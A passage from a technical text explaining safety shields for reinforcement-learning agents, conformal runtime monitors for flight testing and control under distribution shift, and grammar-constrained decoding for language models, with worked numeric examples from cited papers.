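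Developers often add a large penalty for violations, but the agent has to break the invariant to receive the penalty. A shield blocks the dangerous action instead. Because the shield comes from a separate model of the environment, it works from the first step of training, when the agent has learned nothing, and with an agent network of any size.

### An absolute shield for a water tank

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield from a safety requirement in temporal logic and a coarse model of the environment. In one example, an agent learns to run a hot-water tank on as little energy as possible. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three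 seconds after each switch.

The rule about the valve depends on how recently the valve switched, which the water level alone doesn't show. Software therefore translates the requirements into an automaton, a small machine whose state records this information. The requirement that the automaton never enter its error state is then an ordinary invariant.

The model gives ranges for the flows but no probabilities, so the analysis treats the problem as a game. At each step, an opponent picks any flows within the ranges, and the shield's side picks a valve setting. The algorithm works backwards from the error states to find every state from which the opponent can force an error. The shield blocks any action that could lead to one of these states. For example, opening the valve at 94 litres could add 6 litres before the agent may close it again, so the shield allows opening only up to 93 litres.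 It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain away after the valve closes. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

This guarantee holds with certainty, in training and in use, as long as the real tank behaves as the model allows. If the pipe can deliver 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres may cause a flood. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

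A shield can remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Replacement works even with a trained agent that can't be retrained. However, if the shield replaces unsafe actions during training, the agent may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

The team tested shields on the tank, two small grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari game Seaquest. Each shield for the tank, grids and car took at most two seconds to compute. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing the agent's performance.

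### Shields that allow some risk

An absolute shield is much less useful when the environment is random. If a robot's wheels occasionally slip, almost every move near a ledge could end in a fall. In some states, no action is free of risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield that blocks every action with any chance of leading to a violation may block most actions.

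Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare risks instead. (Their conference paper on the method is *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020).) They model the environment as an MDP and use model checking to compute v(s, a) for every state s and action a. This is the lowest achievable probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps if the agent takes action a now and the safest possible actions afterwards. The shield allows a if

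δ · v(s, a) ≤ min v(s, b),

where the minimum is over all actions b available in s, and δ is a threshold between 0 and 1. In other words, an action's risk may be at most 1/δ times that of the safest action.

Suppose three actions have risks of 1%, 2% and 30%. With δ = 0.4, the limit is 0.01/0.4 = 2.5%, so the shield allows the first two and blocks the third. With δ = 0.8, the limit falls to 1.25%, so the shield allows only the 1% action. The 30% action would pass only if δ were at most 1/30.

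Because the limit is relative, the safest action always passes, so the agent always has an action available. If the three risks were 30%, 35% and 90%, a shield with δ = 0.8 would set the limit at 37.5% and allow the first two actions. The rule works poorly when the safest action has no risk, because the limit is then zero for any positive δ and the shield blocks every action with any risk. Heck and colleagues found this in their experiments, so they also tested a variant that adds a fixed margin to the lowest risk instead of multiplying it.

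### Pac-Man and a warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested the rule on Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. In small mazes, they first counted how often each ghost took each turn for each approximate position of Pac-Man. They used these counts to set the probabilities in the MDP.

The safety model leaves out the dots because they affect the score but not the danger. For one maze, this reduced the number of states from about 10^50 to 10^12. That is still too many to analyse at once, so the team analysed each decision separately and included only the positions that the players could reach within ten steps. A short horizon is also justified because the probability of a violation over unlimited time is often 1 whatever the agent does, and because errors in the learned model accumulate as the horizon grows.

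They also computed the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results as if the risks were independent, which can underestimate the danger. If ghosts approach from both ends of a corridor, Pac-Man can escape either one alone, so each separate risk is zero, but he can't escape both.

The table gives the results for 300 training games in each maze. A game ends when Pac-Man has collected every dot, which counts as a win, or when a ghost catches him. Computation times are for a single processor core.

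| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 61 minutes | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

The shield helped the agent greatly, but it did not maintain the invariant "never caught". Even in the smallest maze, the ghost caught the shielded Pac-Man in 16% of games. In the largest maze, the ghosts caught him every time, and the score rose only because he survived long enough to collect more dots. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, a shield that looks ten steps ahead can't stop them from surrounding him. Treating the ghosts separately may also have contributed to the losses.

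In their other experiment, a fork-lift truck had to deliver packages without hitting other trucks. The team shielded only the truck's decisions at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. With no shield, the agent succeeded in 16% of its training runs. Shielding two crossings raised this to 31% and shielding eight raised it to 71%, but shielding more had little effect.

### Why small risks add up

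The rule limits the risk of each decision but not the total risk over a run. The shield evaluates each action as if the agent will take the safest actions from then on, but at the next step it lets the agent take another risk.

Heck and colleagues give an example of the problem, which we can picture as a robot that has to cross three gaps. Each jump carries a 10% chance of falling. The robot can take a safe detour around the first two gaps, but it has to jump the third. The lowest achievable risk is therefore 10% at every gap. Jumping the first gap raises it to 0.1 + 0.9·0.1 = 0.19, which is less than twice as much, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows the jump. It allows the second jump for the same reason. A robot that jumps every time falls with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. If there were 20 optional gaps before the last one, the shield would still allow every jump, and the total risk would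 be 89%.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation likely. They mention a stricter rule that would block any action whose risk exceeds a fixed limit when the worst possible actions follow it. This would bound the total risk, but it could be too restrictive and might leave the agent with no allowed action in some states.

### A budget for the whole run

The robot can jump one of the two optional gaps and keep its total risk below 20%, but it can't jump both. Whether jumping the second gap is acceptable therefore depends on whether the robot jumped the first. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) handles this by adding a risk budget to the state.

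The budget starts at the limit for the whole run. With each action, the agent chooses a budget for every state that might come next. The average of these budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed the current budget. No state's budget may be lower than the lowest achievable risk from that state, so an unsafe state needs a budget of 1.

Suppose the robot starts with a budget of 0.2 and jumps the first gap. The 10% chance of a fall uses up 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The other 0.1 goes to the 90% of cases in which the robot lands safely, so its budget becomes 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.111. Jumping the second gap would need 0.19, so the shield blocks it, but the detour needs only 0.1. If the robot had taken the first detour, it would still have 0.2 and could jump the second gap. The shield also allows the robot to choose randomly between jumping and detouring, so after the first jump it could still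 jump the second gap with a probability of up to about 12%.

Like the certificate functions in the section on collision avoidance, the budget never rises on average, so the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state cannot exceed the starting budget. This bound holds whatever the agent does within the shield, so it applies to the untrained agent as well as the trained one.

The proof requires a finite model with exact probabilities for everything that affects safety. It also needs upper bounds on the lowest achievable risks. Ordinary value iteration approaches these risks from below, as in the delivery robot example, so the team used interval iteration instead.

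Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on a data-streaming task, four grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man with one ghost, with limits on the total risk ranging from 0.1% to 5%. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every task. It also earned far more reward than agents trained with two standard methods for constrained learning. Those agents seemed to learn the safety constraint but never optimized the reward.

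An agent that keeps within the limit can still commit violations during training, because the limit applies to each episode separately. The Pac-Man agent trained for 500,000 steps in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with a limit of 1%. Over 500 full-length episodes, that limit allows an average of five violations. If a single violation during training would be a disaster, the developer needs to set a much lower limit or train in a simulator.

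### What the shield cannot observe

An absolute shield prevents every violation and never interferes with a safe agent. Heck and colleagues prove that when the limit is a probability, no shield of the usual kind can both enforce the limit and never interfere with a safe agent. In their example, the environment moves the agent left or right with equal probability. On each side, the agent can choose a safe action or one that always causes a violation, and the limit on total risk is 50%.

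An agent that chooses the bad action only on the left meets the limit, and so does one that chooses it only on the right. When the agent is on the left and about to choose the bad action, the shield can't observe what the agent would have done on the right. If the shield allows the bad action on both sides, the total risk may be 100%. If it blocks the bad action on either side, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit. The budget method avoids this problem because the agent has to divide its budget between left and right before it knows where it will go.

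For agents that don't manage a budget, Heck and colleagues build the shield up gradually, starting with one that allows only the safest actions. The software then checks choices that the agent has made or tried to make, and permits each one only if the worst combination of permitted choices stays within the limit. These choices can come from old logs, or the software can collect them while the shield is running. If it collects them while the shield is running, it must wait until an episode ends to update the shield, because updating it sooner can break the guarantee.

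The table compares shields on two tasks, drone delivery with a risk limit of 20% and power management with a limit of 5%. In both, the agent ignores safety and pursues only its reward. "Allowed" is the share of its actions that the shield lets through.

| Shield | Drone: risk | Drone: allowed | Power: risk | Power: allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24% | 100% | 48% | 100% |
| Absolute | 0% | 21% | 0% | 77% |
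| Relative risk, fixed margin | 24% | 100% | 48% | 100% |
| Built while running | 16% | 54% | 5% | 84% |
| Built from logs | 20% | 66% | 5% | 85% |
| Built from logs, ignoring history | 5% | 24% | 4% | 84% |

The relative-risk shield had no effect here, and in several other cases it was as strict as the absolute one. The shields that Heck and colleagues built up gradually stayed within the limit and allowed more than the absolute shield. On the drone task, most of this advantage disappeared when the shield ignored the agent's earlier actions, because what it can allow next depends on them, as with the robot's first and second jumps.

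Keeping track of history made these shields slower and larger, but still practical. The slowest handled about 700 decisions per second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. The largest model had about 87,000 states.

### Learning the model from data

The budget method and the gradually built shields both assume that the transition probabilities are exact. This is a strange assumption in reinforcement learning, where the agent is supposed to learn about an unknown environment. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exact probabilities with sets estimated from samples, such as the intervals of an interval MDP. Each action the agent takes must then stay within its budget under the worst probabilities in those sets.

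Suppose the data show only that the robot's chance of falling at each gap is between 8% and 13%. In the worst case, one optional jump and the final jump have a combined risk of 0.13 + 0.87·0.13 ≈ 24.3%, so a shield with a 20% limit blocks every optional jump. If more data lower the upper end to 10.5%, the worst-case risk drops to 19.9% and the robot may make one optional jump.

This gives a PAC guarantee that every agent following the shield meets the limit. The experiments showed that shields based on single estimated probabilities can violate the limit, while the robust shields kept to it and allowed more reward as the number of samples grew. The samples have to come from earlier runs, which may have caused the violations that the shield is meant to prevent, or from a simulator, which may give the wrong probabilities.

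Other work makes different assumptions about the data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds an interval MDP from a fixed dataset and guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the allowed actions are safe enough in the true environment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield as the agent learns the transition probabilities, but the developer must know in advance which transitions are possible.

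A shield can also learn the risk directly, without a model of the environment. *ProSh* (2025) combines a risk budget with a critic, a network that estimates future risk. Its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to estimate whether an option, a planned sequence of actions, will finish safely. In simulated navigation tasks, shielding whole options made training considerably safer than shielding each step separately, with similar task performance. A developer who wants a guarantee from such a shield must first bound the critic's error, which brings back the problem of verifying a neural network.

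### Large state spaces and strict limits

Even a simplified safety model can become too large. The Pac-Man model in the 2025 experiments had over 100,000 states with one ghost, and a second ghost would multiply that by roughly 300. Analysing only the decisions that matter, as in the warehouse, reduces the work. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) instead computes the shield while the agent runs, checking only what could happen within a limited number of steps. This avoids a table covering every state, but the computation has to finish before the agent needs its next action. Checking only a few steps ahead also misses dangers that develop slowly, such as being surrounded by ghosts.

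The shield also needs access to the current state. In Seaquest, the agent worked from the screen image, but the shield read the oxygen level and the submarine's depth directly from the simulator. A shield that had to estimate these values from the image could make the same kinds of errors as TaxiNet.

Shielding often speeds up learning when a violation would end the episode, because the agent can continue and learn from later steps. It can also slow learning down. In two of the 2025 grid worlds, the shortest path to the goal ran through lava. The unshielded agent learned this path almost immediately, while the shielded agent took much longer to find the safe route. The budget also makes learning harder, because the agent has to learn how to use it as well as how to act.

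If the limit is too strict, the agent may never finish its task. In a slippery corridor with a pit, Heck and colleagues' absolute shield allowed 2% of the actions that a reward-seeking agent chose. With a risk limit of 20%, the shield built from logs allowed 97%. The agent's risk without a shield was 12.5%, already below that limit, so there was little reason to block anything.

Jansen and colleagues deal with a stuck agent by lowering δ until it makes progress again, then restoring the old value. This needs no new model checking, because the risks are already in the table. But it relaxes the shield exactly when the only way forward may be dangerous. With a risk budget, the agent can take such a step only if the step's risk is within the remaining budget.

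## A flight-test monitor that predicts violations

The shields in the last section need the probability of every transition, or at least a range for it. Test pilots often fly aircraft before anyone has a model that provides these. They perform aggressive manoeuvres partly to measure how the aircraft responds, and they need to know when to abort before a manoeuvre becomes dangerous.

In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) built a runtime monitor that predicts violations during flight tests. Their invariant is that sideways acceleration stays below 0.5 g, and the monitor has to warn the pilot at least 0.25 seconds before a violation. It has a statistical guarantee that, of the flights that become unsafe, at most a chosen share will lack a timely warning.

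### From simulated flights to a warning

In the test manoeuvre, the pilot applies the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each way. The team simulated this with a linear model of flight dynamics from the US Air Force's test pilot school. Because the aircraft's true parameters are unknown, the team drew them at random from a known range for each simulated flight. They ran simulations until 50 flights had broken the limit, and kept the safe flights too.

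The monitor first forecasts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead, using a linear model of the last three readings. Each reading has six numbers, including the roll rate, the yaw rate and the sideways acceleration. A nearest-neighbour classifier then compares the forecast with stored forecasts from the simulated flights. Its score is the squared distance to the nearest unsafe example minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one, so a low score means danger. Conformal calibration sets the score at which the alarm sounds.

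To calibrate the alarm, the software scores each of the 50 unsafe examples against all the others. If the pilot accepts a miss rate of 10%, the alarm threshold is the 46th smallest of these scores. The next subsection explains why it is the 46th.

Feldman and colleagues built ten such monitors, each from its own 50 unsafe flights, and tested them on 500 simulated flights. The share of missed alarms stayed below the target at every setting, and most safe flights passed without an alarm. The classifier did worse without the forecasting step. A simpler monitor, which used only the forecast sideways acceleration, raised fewer false alarms than the full method, but it requires a limit that software can check during flight. The classifier is meant for cases where safety depends on a slow structural analysis or on a pilot's judgement afterwards.

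The guarantee covers missed alarms but not false ones, so a monitor that always sounds the alarm would satisfy it. Even a fairly good monitor can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 10 in 1,000 flights become unsafe, and the monitor misses 5% of those and sounds in 5% of the safe flights. It will raise about 50 false alarms for every 9 or 10 real ones.

The warning time is also short. People take roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, so a pilot would barely have time to begin aborting. An earlier warning would need a longer forecast, which would usually have larger errors.

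### Why the 95th smallest error

Conformal prediction is easiest to follow with the simpler monitor, which forecasts sideways acceleration directly. Suppose an engineer has 99 recorded flights that were not used to train the predictor, and accepts a 5% error rate.

1. Run the predictor on each flight and record one score, the largest amount by which the real acceleration exceeded its forecast.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 95th smallest as the safety margin.
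3. In a new flight, add the margin to every forecast and warn the pilot if the sum reaches the limit.

If the margin is 0.06 g, a forecast of 0.42 g becomes 0.48 g and triggers no warning, while a forecast of 0.45 g becomes 0.51 g and triggers one.

The new flight's score, which is still unknown, brings the total to 100. If the flight comes from the same distribution as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It exceeds the margin only if it lands in the top five, which has a 5% chance of happening. In general, with n calibration runs and an error target of δ, the margin is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

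This argument holds however good the predictor is and however its errors are distributed, though a bad predictor gets a large margin. It requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 runs is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

It also needs at least 19 runs to meet a 5% target. With fewer, the required score would be larger than any recorded, so no finite margin would be enough. The 50 unsafe flights in the case study can support a miss rate as low as 1/51, or about 2%.

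Each flight has one score, its largest error, so the margin covers the whole flight at once. If the engineer had scored a single moment instead, the 5% would apply to each forecast separately, and a flight with many forecasts could have a much higher chance of an error larger than the margin.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% figure is an average over new flights and over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. The engineer has only one set, and the share of future flights that the margin covers varies from set to set, following a beta distribution, as Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) explain in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*. With 99 runs and a 5% target, the distribution is Beta(95, 5), with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of about 0.02. About one set in 20 gives a margin that covers less than 91% of future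 flights, and an engineer with such a set has an error rate of over 9% without knowing it.

With 9,999 runs, the standard deviation would fall to 0.002. If more data isn't available, the engineer can choose a larger margin. If they use the second-largest of the 99 scores as the margin, they can be 96% confident that it covers at least 95% of future flights.

Neither remedy gives a guarantee for a particular manoeuvre. Suppose 90% of flights are routine and the margin covers 99% of them, while the other 10% are difficult and the margin covers only 59%. Average coverage is still 95%, but a pilot about to fly a difficult manoeuvre has a 41% chance of exceeding the margin.

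*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for systems with a few distinct kinds of behaviour. For example, a car at a junction may turn left, turn right or go straight, and perhaps only going straight is dangerous. The method generates possible futures, sorts them by behaviour and calibrates each kind separately, so each kind needs its own calibration runs. Ten difficult flights out of the 99 would be too few for a 5% target.

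### Requirements that extend over time

The acceleration limit applies to each moment separately, but a requirement such as "the aircraft returns to its target speed within five seconds" covers a period of time. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for expressing such requirements on measured quantities. It also gives each requirement a robustness, a number that is positive when the requirement is met and negative when it is violated. For "the sideways acceleration stays below 0.5 g for the next two seconds", the robustness is the limit minus the peak acceleration during that time. A peak of 0.44 g gives a robustness of 0.06, and a peak of 0.53 g gives −0.03. When "and" joins two requirements, the robustness is the smaller of their two values.

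*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) presents two monitors for such requirements. Both start from a forecast of the system's future states, which can come from any predictor, including a neural network.

The direct monitor computes the robustness of the forecast and uses calibration runs to bound how far this value overstates the real robustness. Suppose the 95th smallest overstatement in 99 runs is 0.04. If the forecast robustness is 0.06, the real robustness is at least 0.02 with probability 95%, and the monitor raises no alarm. If the forecast robustness is 0.03, the lower bound is −0.01, and the monitor raises an alarm.

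The indirect monitor puts a margin around each future state and finds the lowest robustness that any trajectory within those margins could have. An engineer can then see which future moment caused the alarm. But all the margins have to hold at once, so a 5% error target divided equally among 20 future steps leaves 0.25% for each. That requires at least 399 calibration runs, compared with 19 for a single 5% target.

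Some earlier monitors used a network trained to predict the robustness of one requirement, so engineers had to retrain it whenever the requirement changed. Lindemann and colleagues avoid this retraining by predicting states instead. They tested both monitors in simulations of an F-16 aircraft and a self-driving car. The guarantee applies to a check at one chosen time, and repeating the check throughout a run increases the chance of an error.

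### When the calibration data no longer fit

The strongest objection to these monitors is that the system in use may differ from the one in the calibration data. Feldman and colleagues treat the real aircraft as one more draw from the simulator's range of parameters. If the aircraft's parameters lie outside that range, or if the pilot flies another manoeuvre, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the forecast errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero and turbulence doubles their size. A two-sided margin that covered 95% of the errors now covers 67%, and the change cannot be detected from the calibration data. Flight testing is especially prone to this problem because it is meant to explore behaviour that nobody has measured.

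A monitor can also cause the shift by intervening. Tabbara and colleagues simulated a car that must overtake another vehicle while avoiding oncoming traffic. Its ordinary controller ignores the other vehicles. A learned safety filter predicts how safe the next state will be and subtracts a conformal margin. If the result is zero or less, the filter hands control to a learned safety controller.

A larger margin makes the safety controller take over earlier, but this did not reliably reduce violations in the experiments. Of five separately trained filters, the one with the largest margin had a 22% violation rate, and the one with the smallest had 2%. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that early interventions put the safety controller into situations that its training had not covered. They also note that they ran only 50 trials per setting.

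### Enlarging the margin

If an engineer can bound how much the distribution will change, they can enlarge the margin in advance. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) does this for signal temporal logic (STL) monitors.

If no event's probability can change by more than 3 percentage points between calibration and use, a margin with a 2% error rate in calibration will have an error rate of at most 5% in use. The engineer therefore takes the 98th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 95th. If probabilities could change by 5 points, no finite margin would be enough. The engineer could instead limit how much each error can grow. If that limit is 0.02 g, a margin of 0.06 g becomes 0.08 g.

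Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to keep the enlargement small. They assume the car can observe a quantity that tracks the change, such as traffic density. A generative model produces synthetic calibration data for the current value of that quantity, and the margin only has to cover the difference between the synthetic and real data.

They tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, using ten environments that differed increasingly from the original. Five of these had supplied training data for the generative model. The enlarged margins met their 90% coverage target in all ten environments, and the car almost never collided. A planner with fixed calibration data collided often when it planned the whole route in advance, and less often when it replanned at every step. Using synthetic data without enlarging the margins also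 led to violations.

The guarantee depends on the limit being right, and Rahaman and colleagues say that nobody can know it without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few runs in the new environment or from data for similar environments. They leave the case where other road users react to the car to later work. Planning may also be too slow. Each planning step took less than 0.5 seconds with up to 1,000 synthetic samples, which they consider fast enough, but the simulated car moves in steps of 0.125 seconds.

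A monitor may also work under a shift that its guarantee does not cover. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) tested a conformal shield on a learned throttle controller for a simulated F-16, which had to be close to its target airspeed at the end of each run. They calibrated the shield in undisturbed flight, then tested it with added noise, delays, a weaker throttle and a different aerodynamic model. Under the strongest disturbances, the controller met this requirement in 60% of runs without a shield, 75% with a simple rule that limited throttle changes and 95% with the conformal shield. In undisturbed flight, the conformal shield increased the time the aircraft took to settle at a new speed from 2.3 to 6.3 seconds.

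This is a measured rate, although Beirami and Islam describe it as a strong probabilistic guarantee under distribution shift. Their procedure makes enlarging the margin optional, and the basic margin was set to cover only 70% of one-step errors. Each percentage comes from 20 runs. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 19 successes in 20 runs is 75% to nearly 100%, so the advantage over the simple rule could be due to chance.

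If the mix of conditions changes but the system behaves as before in each condition, the engineer can reweight the calibration data instead. For example, if gusty flights make up 10% of the calibration set but 50% of flights in use, each gusty flight should count nine times as much as a calm one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, estimate such weights when learning STL rules from data. They need some deployment data to do this.

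### Updating the margin during use

Adaptive conformal inference needs no limit on the shift. After each prediction, the software checks whether the error exceeded the margin and adjusts the margin for the next one. If α is the target error rate and αₜ the rate it uses to choose the margin at step t, the update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, every miss lowers αₜ by 0.045, which widens the margin, and every success raises it by 0.005. One miss therefore cancels nine successes, which corresponds to a miss rate of 10%.

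This balance holds for any data, because the method uses the largest possible margin whenever αₜ falls to zero or below. Starting from 0.1, αₜ reaches that point after three misses in a row. These settings allow at most 12 misses in the first 100 steps and 102 in the first 1,000. According to *When World Models Lie* (2026), a larger step size adapts faster but is less stable.

The guarantee applies only to the long-run average, so the misses may cluster in the few minutes when the aircraft is in most danger. The method also has to observe the true outcome after each prediction, as *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes. That works for forecasts of acceleration, because the aircraft's sensors soon measure the actual value. It works less well for the miss rate in the flight-test case study, because updating that rate would require real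 flights to become unsafe, and when a pilot aborts after a warning, nobody learns whether the warning was necessary.

In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out that the update is the same size for a minor violation as for a severe one. They replace errₜ with errₜ(1 + βc), where c measures the severity of the violation from 0 to 1 and β is a chosen weight. With β = 4 and the settings above, a miss that causes the worst possible violation lowers αₜ by 0.245 instead of 0.045. They prove that the long-run violation rate is at most α and the average severity per step is at most α/β.

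The table shows how often the system broke its constraint in a standard control task, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Each run had 10,000 steps.

| Target error rate | Violations with standard update | Violations with cost-aware update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 23.37% | 4.85% |
| 10% | 5.98% | 1.53% |
| 1% | 0.89% | 0.30% |

The rates are below the targets because a prediction error does not always lead to a violation. At the 10% target, the cost-aware version performed about 7% worse on the task itself.

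Wu and colleagues assume that some action always satisfies the constraint, even with the largest margin. They suggest that an emergency manoeuvre such as braking or hovering can serve as that action. A drone may be able to hover, but an aeroplane may have no comparable action during a violent manoeuvre.

For classifiers already in use, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) takes another approach and looks for the shift before adapting to it.

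### Counting the failures of the whole system

Tabbara and colleagues test the finished system to deal with the shift that their filter causes. They fix the controllers, the margins and the switching rule, run the whole system from random starting states and count the runs with a violation. If k of N runs have a violation, they describe the probability of a safe run with the distribution Beta(N − k, k + 1). The 5% point of this distribution is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound from the first section.

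The car's ordinary controller had a violation in 46% of runs. Combining all five safety filters, by using whichever predicted the safest outcome at each step, reduced this to 4%, or 2 of 50 runs. With 95% confidence, the true failure rate for the combined filters is below about 12%. The same 4% rate over 1,000 runs would lower that bound to about 5%.

This test includes the effects of every intervention, so it accounts for how the filter changes the states the car visits. However, the starting states and traffic in the test must still match those in use, and engineers must repeat the test if they change a controller or a margin. The test also gives the same figure for every run, whereas a predictive monitor can warn that the current run is going wrong. Lindemann and colleagues point out that even if a system is certified as safe with probability 0.99, the current run may be among the other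 1%.

### Who assures the monitor?

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that a learned component cannot be assured on its own. Engineers can sometimes hope that conventional safety-critical software is free of faults, because they can check it against a specification. A neural network usually has no such specification, and attackers can easily find inputs on which it fails. Networks in real use are too large for most verifiers, and testing cannot rule out remaining failures.

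Bensalem and colleagues therefore propose putting a runtime monitor beside the network. They argue that a monitor that rejects every input makes the network harmless but useless, while a less strict one might keep most of the safety and most of the usefulness.

The claim about learned components is too broad, because a verifier can check a network with only a few input variables, such as the collision-avoidance controller, on every possible input. The argument is much stronger for a camera network. But the extreme case shows that the system is safe only if rejecting an input is safe, which again requires a safe fallback action.

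The monitor also needs assurance. In conventional software it can check a written condition, but if engineers can describe a network only through examples, the monitor has to learn from examples too. Bensalem and colleagues suggest grouping the network's past inputs, or the features it computes from them, into boxes of good and bad behaviour. The monitor accepts a new input that falls in a good box and rejects one that falls in a bad box. One statistical bound would cover the errors within each box, and another would cover the chance that a future input falls in any box. They leave combining the two bounds to future work.

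If a statistical guarantee is acceptable for the monitor, it could be acceptable for the network too, so the monitor has to offer some other advantage. Suppose a controller fails in 1 run in 100, and a monitor misses at most 5% of those failures. If every warning leads to a safe recovery, the combined system fails in at most 1 run in 2,000. Being 95% confident of the 5% miss rate takes 59 unsafe runs with no misses, or about 5,900 runs in total. By the rule of three, testing the combined system directly takes about 6,000 runs without a failure, so the monitor saves almost no testing in real test flights.

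Calibration has an advantage over a direct test, which may fail, because it moves the alarm threshold until the monitor meets its target, though this causes more false alarms. Producing the unsafe runs in a simulator, as Feldman and colleagues did, could also reduce the work, but then the guarantee depends on the simulator. Simple monitors avoid this problem. For example, a program that compares a distance sensor's reading with a one-metre limit needs no training data, and engineers can verify it like any other small program.

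## A language model forced to follow a grammar

Some rules for a language model's output are easy to check. For example, if a clinic's software expects records in JSON, a common text format for data, a parser can check whether an output follows the JSON grammar, the rules that define which texts are valid. A monitor could run this check on the finished output and reject it if it fails. Constrained decoding instead uses the parser during generation, so the model can't complete an invalid output.

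A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software draws one at random and adds it to the text. This repeats until the software draws a special stop token. The software can draw any token, as the first section explained, so even a very good model will occasionally put a comma where the grammar forbids one.

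### How the mask works

Constrained decoding adds a check before each draw:

1. The parser reads the text so far and updates its state.
2. The software finds every token that would leave at least one way to complete the text validly. It permits the stop token only if the text is already complete.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. The list of permitted and forbidden tokens is the mask.
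4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and draws a token.

Suppose the clinic accepts only {"approved": true} or {"approved": false}, and the model has generated everything up to the colon. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "true" 0.3, "false" 0.1 and "maybe" 0.1. The mask removes "yes" and "maybe", and dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.4, gives "true" a probability of 0.75 and "false" 0.25.

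The mask is in effect an absolute shield whose actions are tokens, and the proof that it works has the same two parts as the proof for an ordinary program in the first section. The invariant is that the text so far can still become a valid output. It holds for the empty text, and no permitted token can break it. Since the model can stop only when the text is complete, every completed output satisfies the grammar. The proof requires no assumptions about the model, so it also covers an untrained model or one whose prompt contains an attacker's instructions.

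*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) describes a variant that draws a token first and checks only that one. If the token fails, the software sets its probability to zero and draws again, without rerunning the model. Both versions need access to the model's probabilities, so a customer who receives only finished text can't add either one.

### Tokens, symbols and unfinished outputs

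Grammars are written in symbols such as brackets, numbers and keywords, but a model's tokens often don't match them. One token may contain only part of a keyword, and another may contain both a closing quotation mark and a closing bracket. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) therefore defines the mask in terms of bytes, the units in which computers store text. A token is legal if adding its bytes to the text leaves at least one valid completion.

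*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a language for logical formulas whose only operators starting with "bv" are "bvand", "bvor" and "bvlshr". If the model has generated "b" and "v" as separate tokens, the parser has not yet received a complete operator. A second component, the lexer, tracks the unfinished word and determines that the next character must be "a", "o" or "l".

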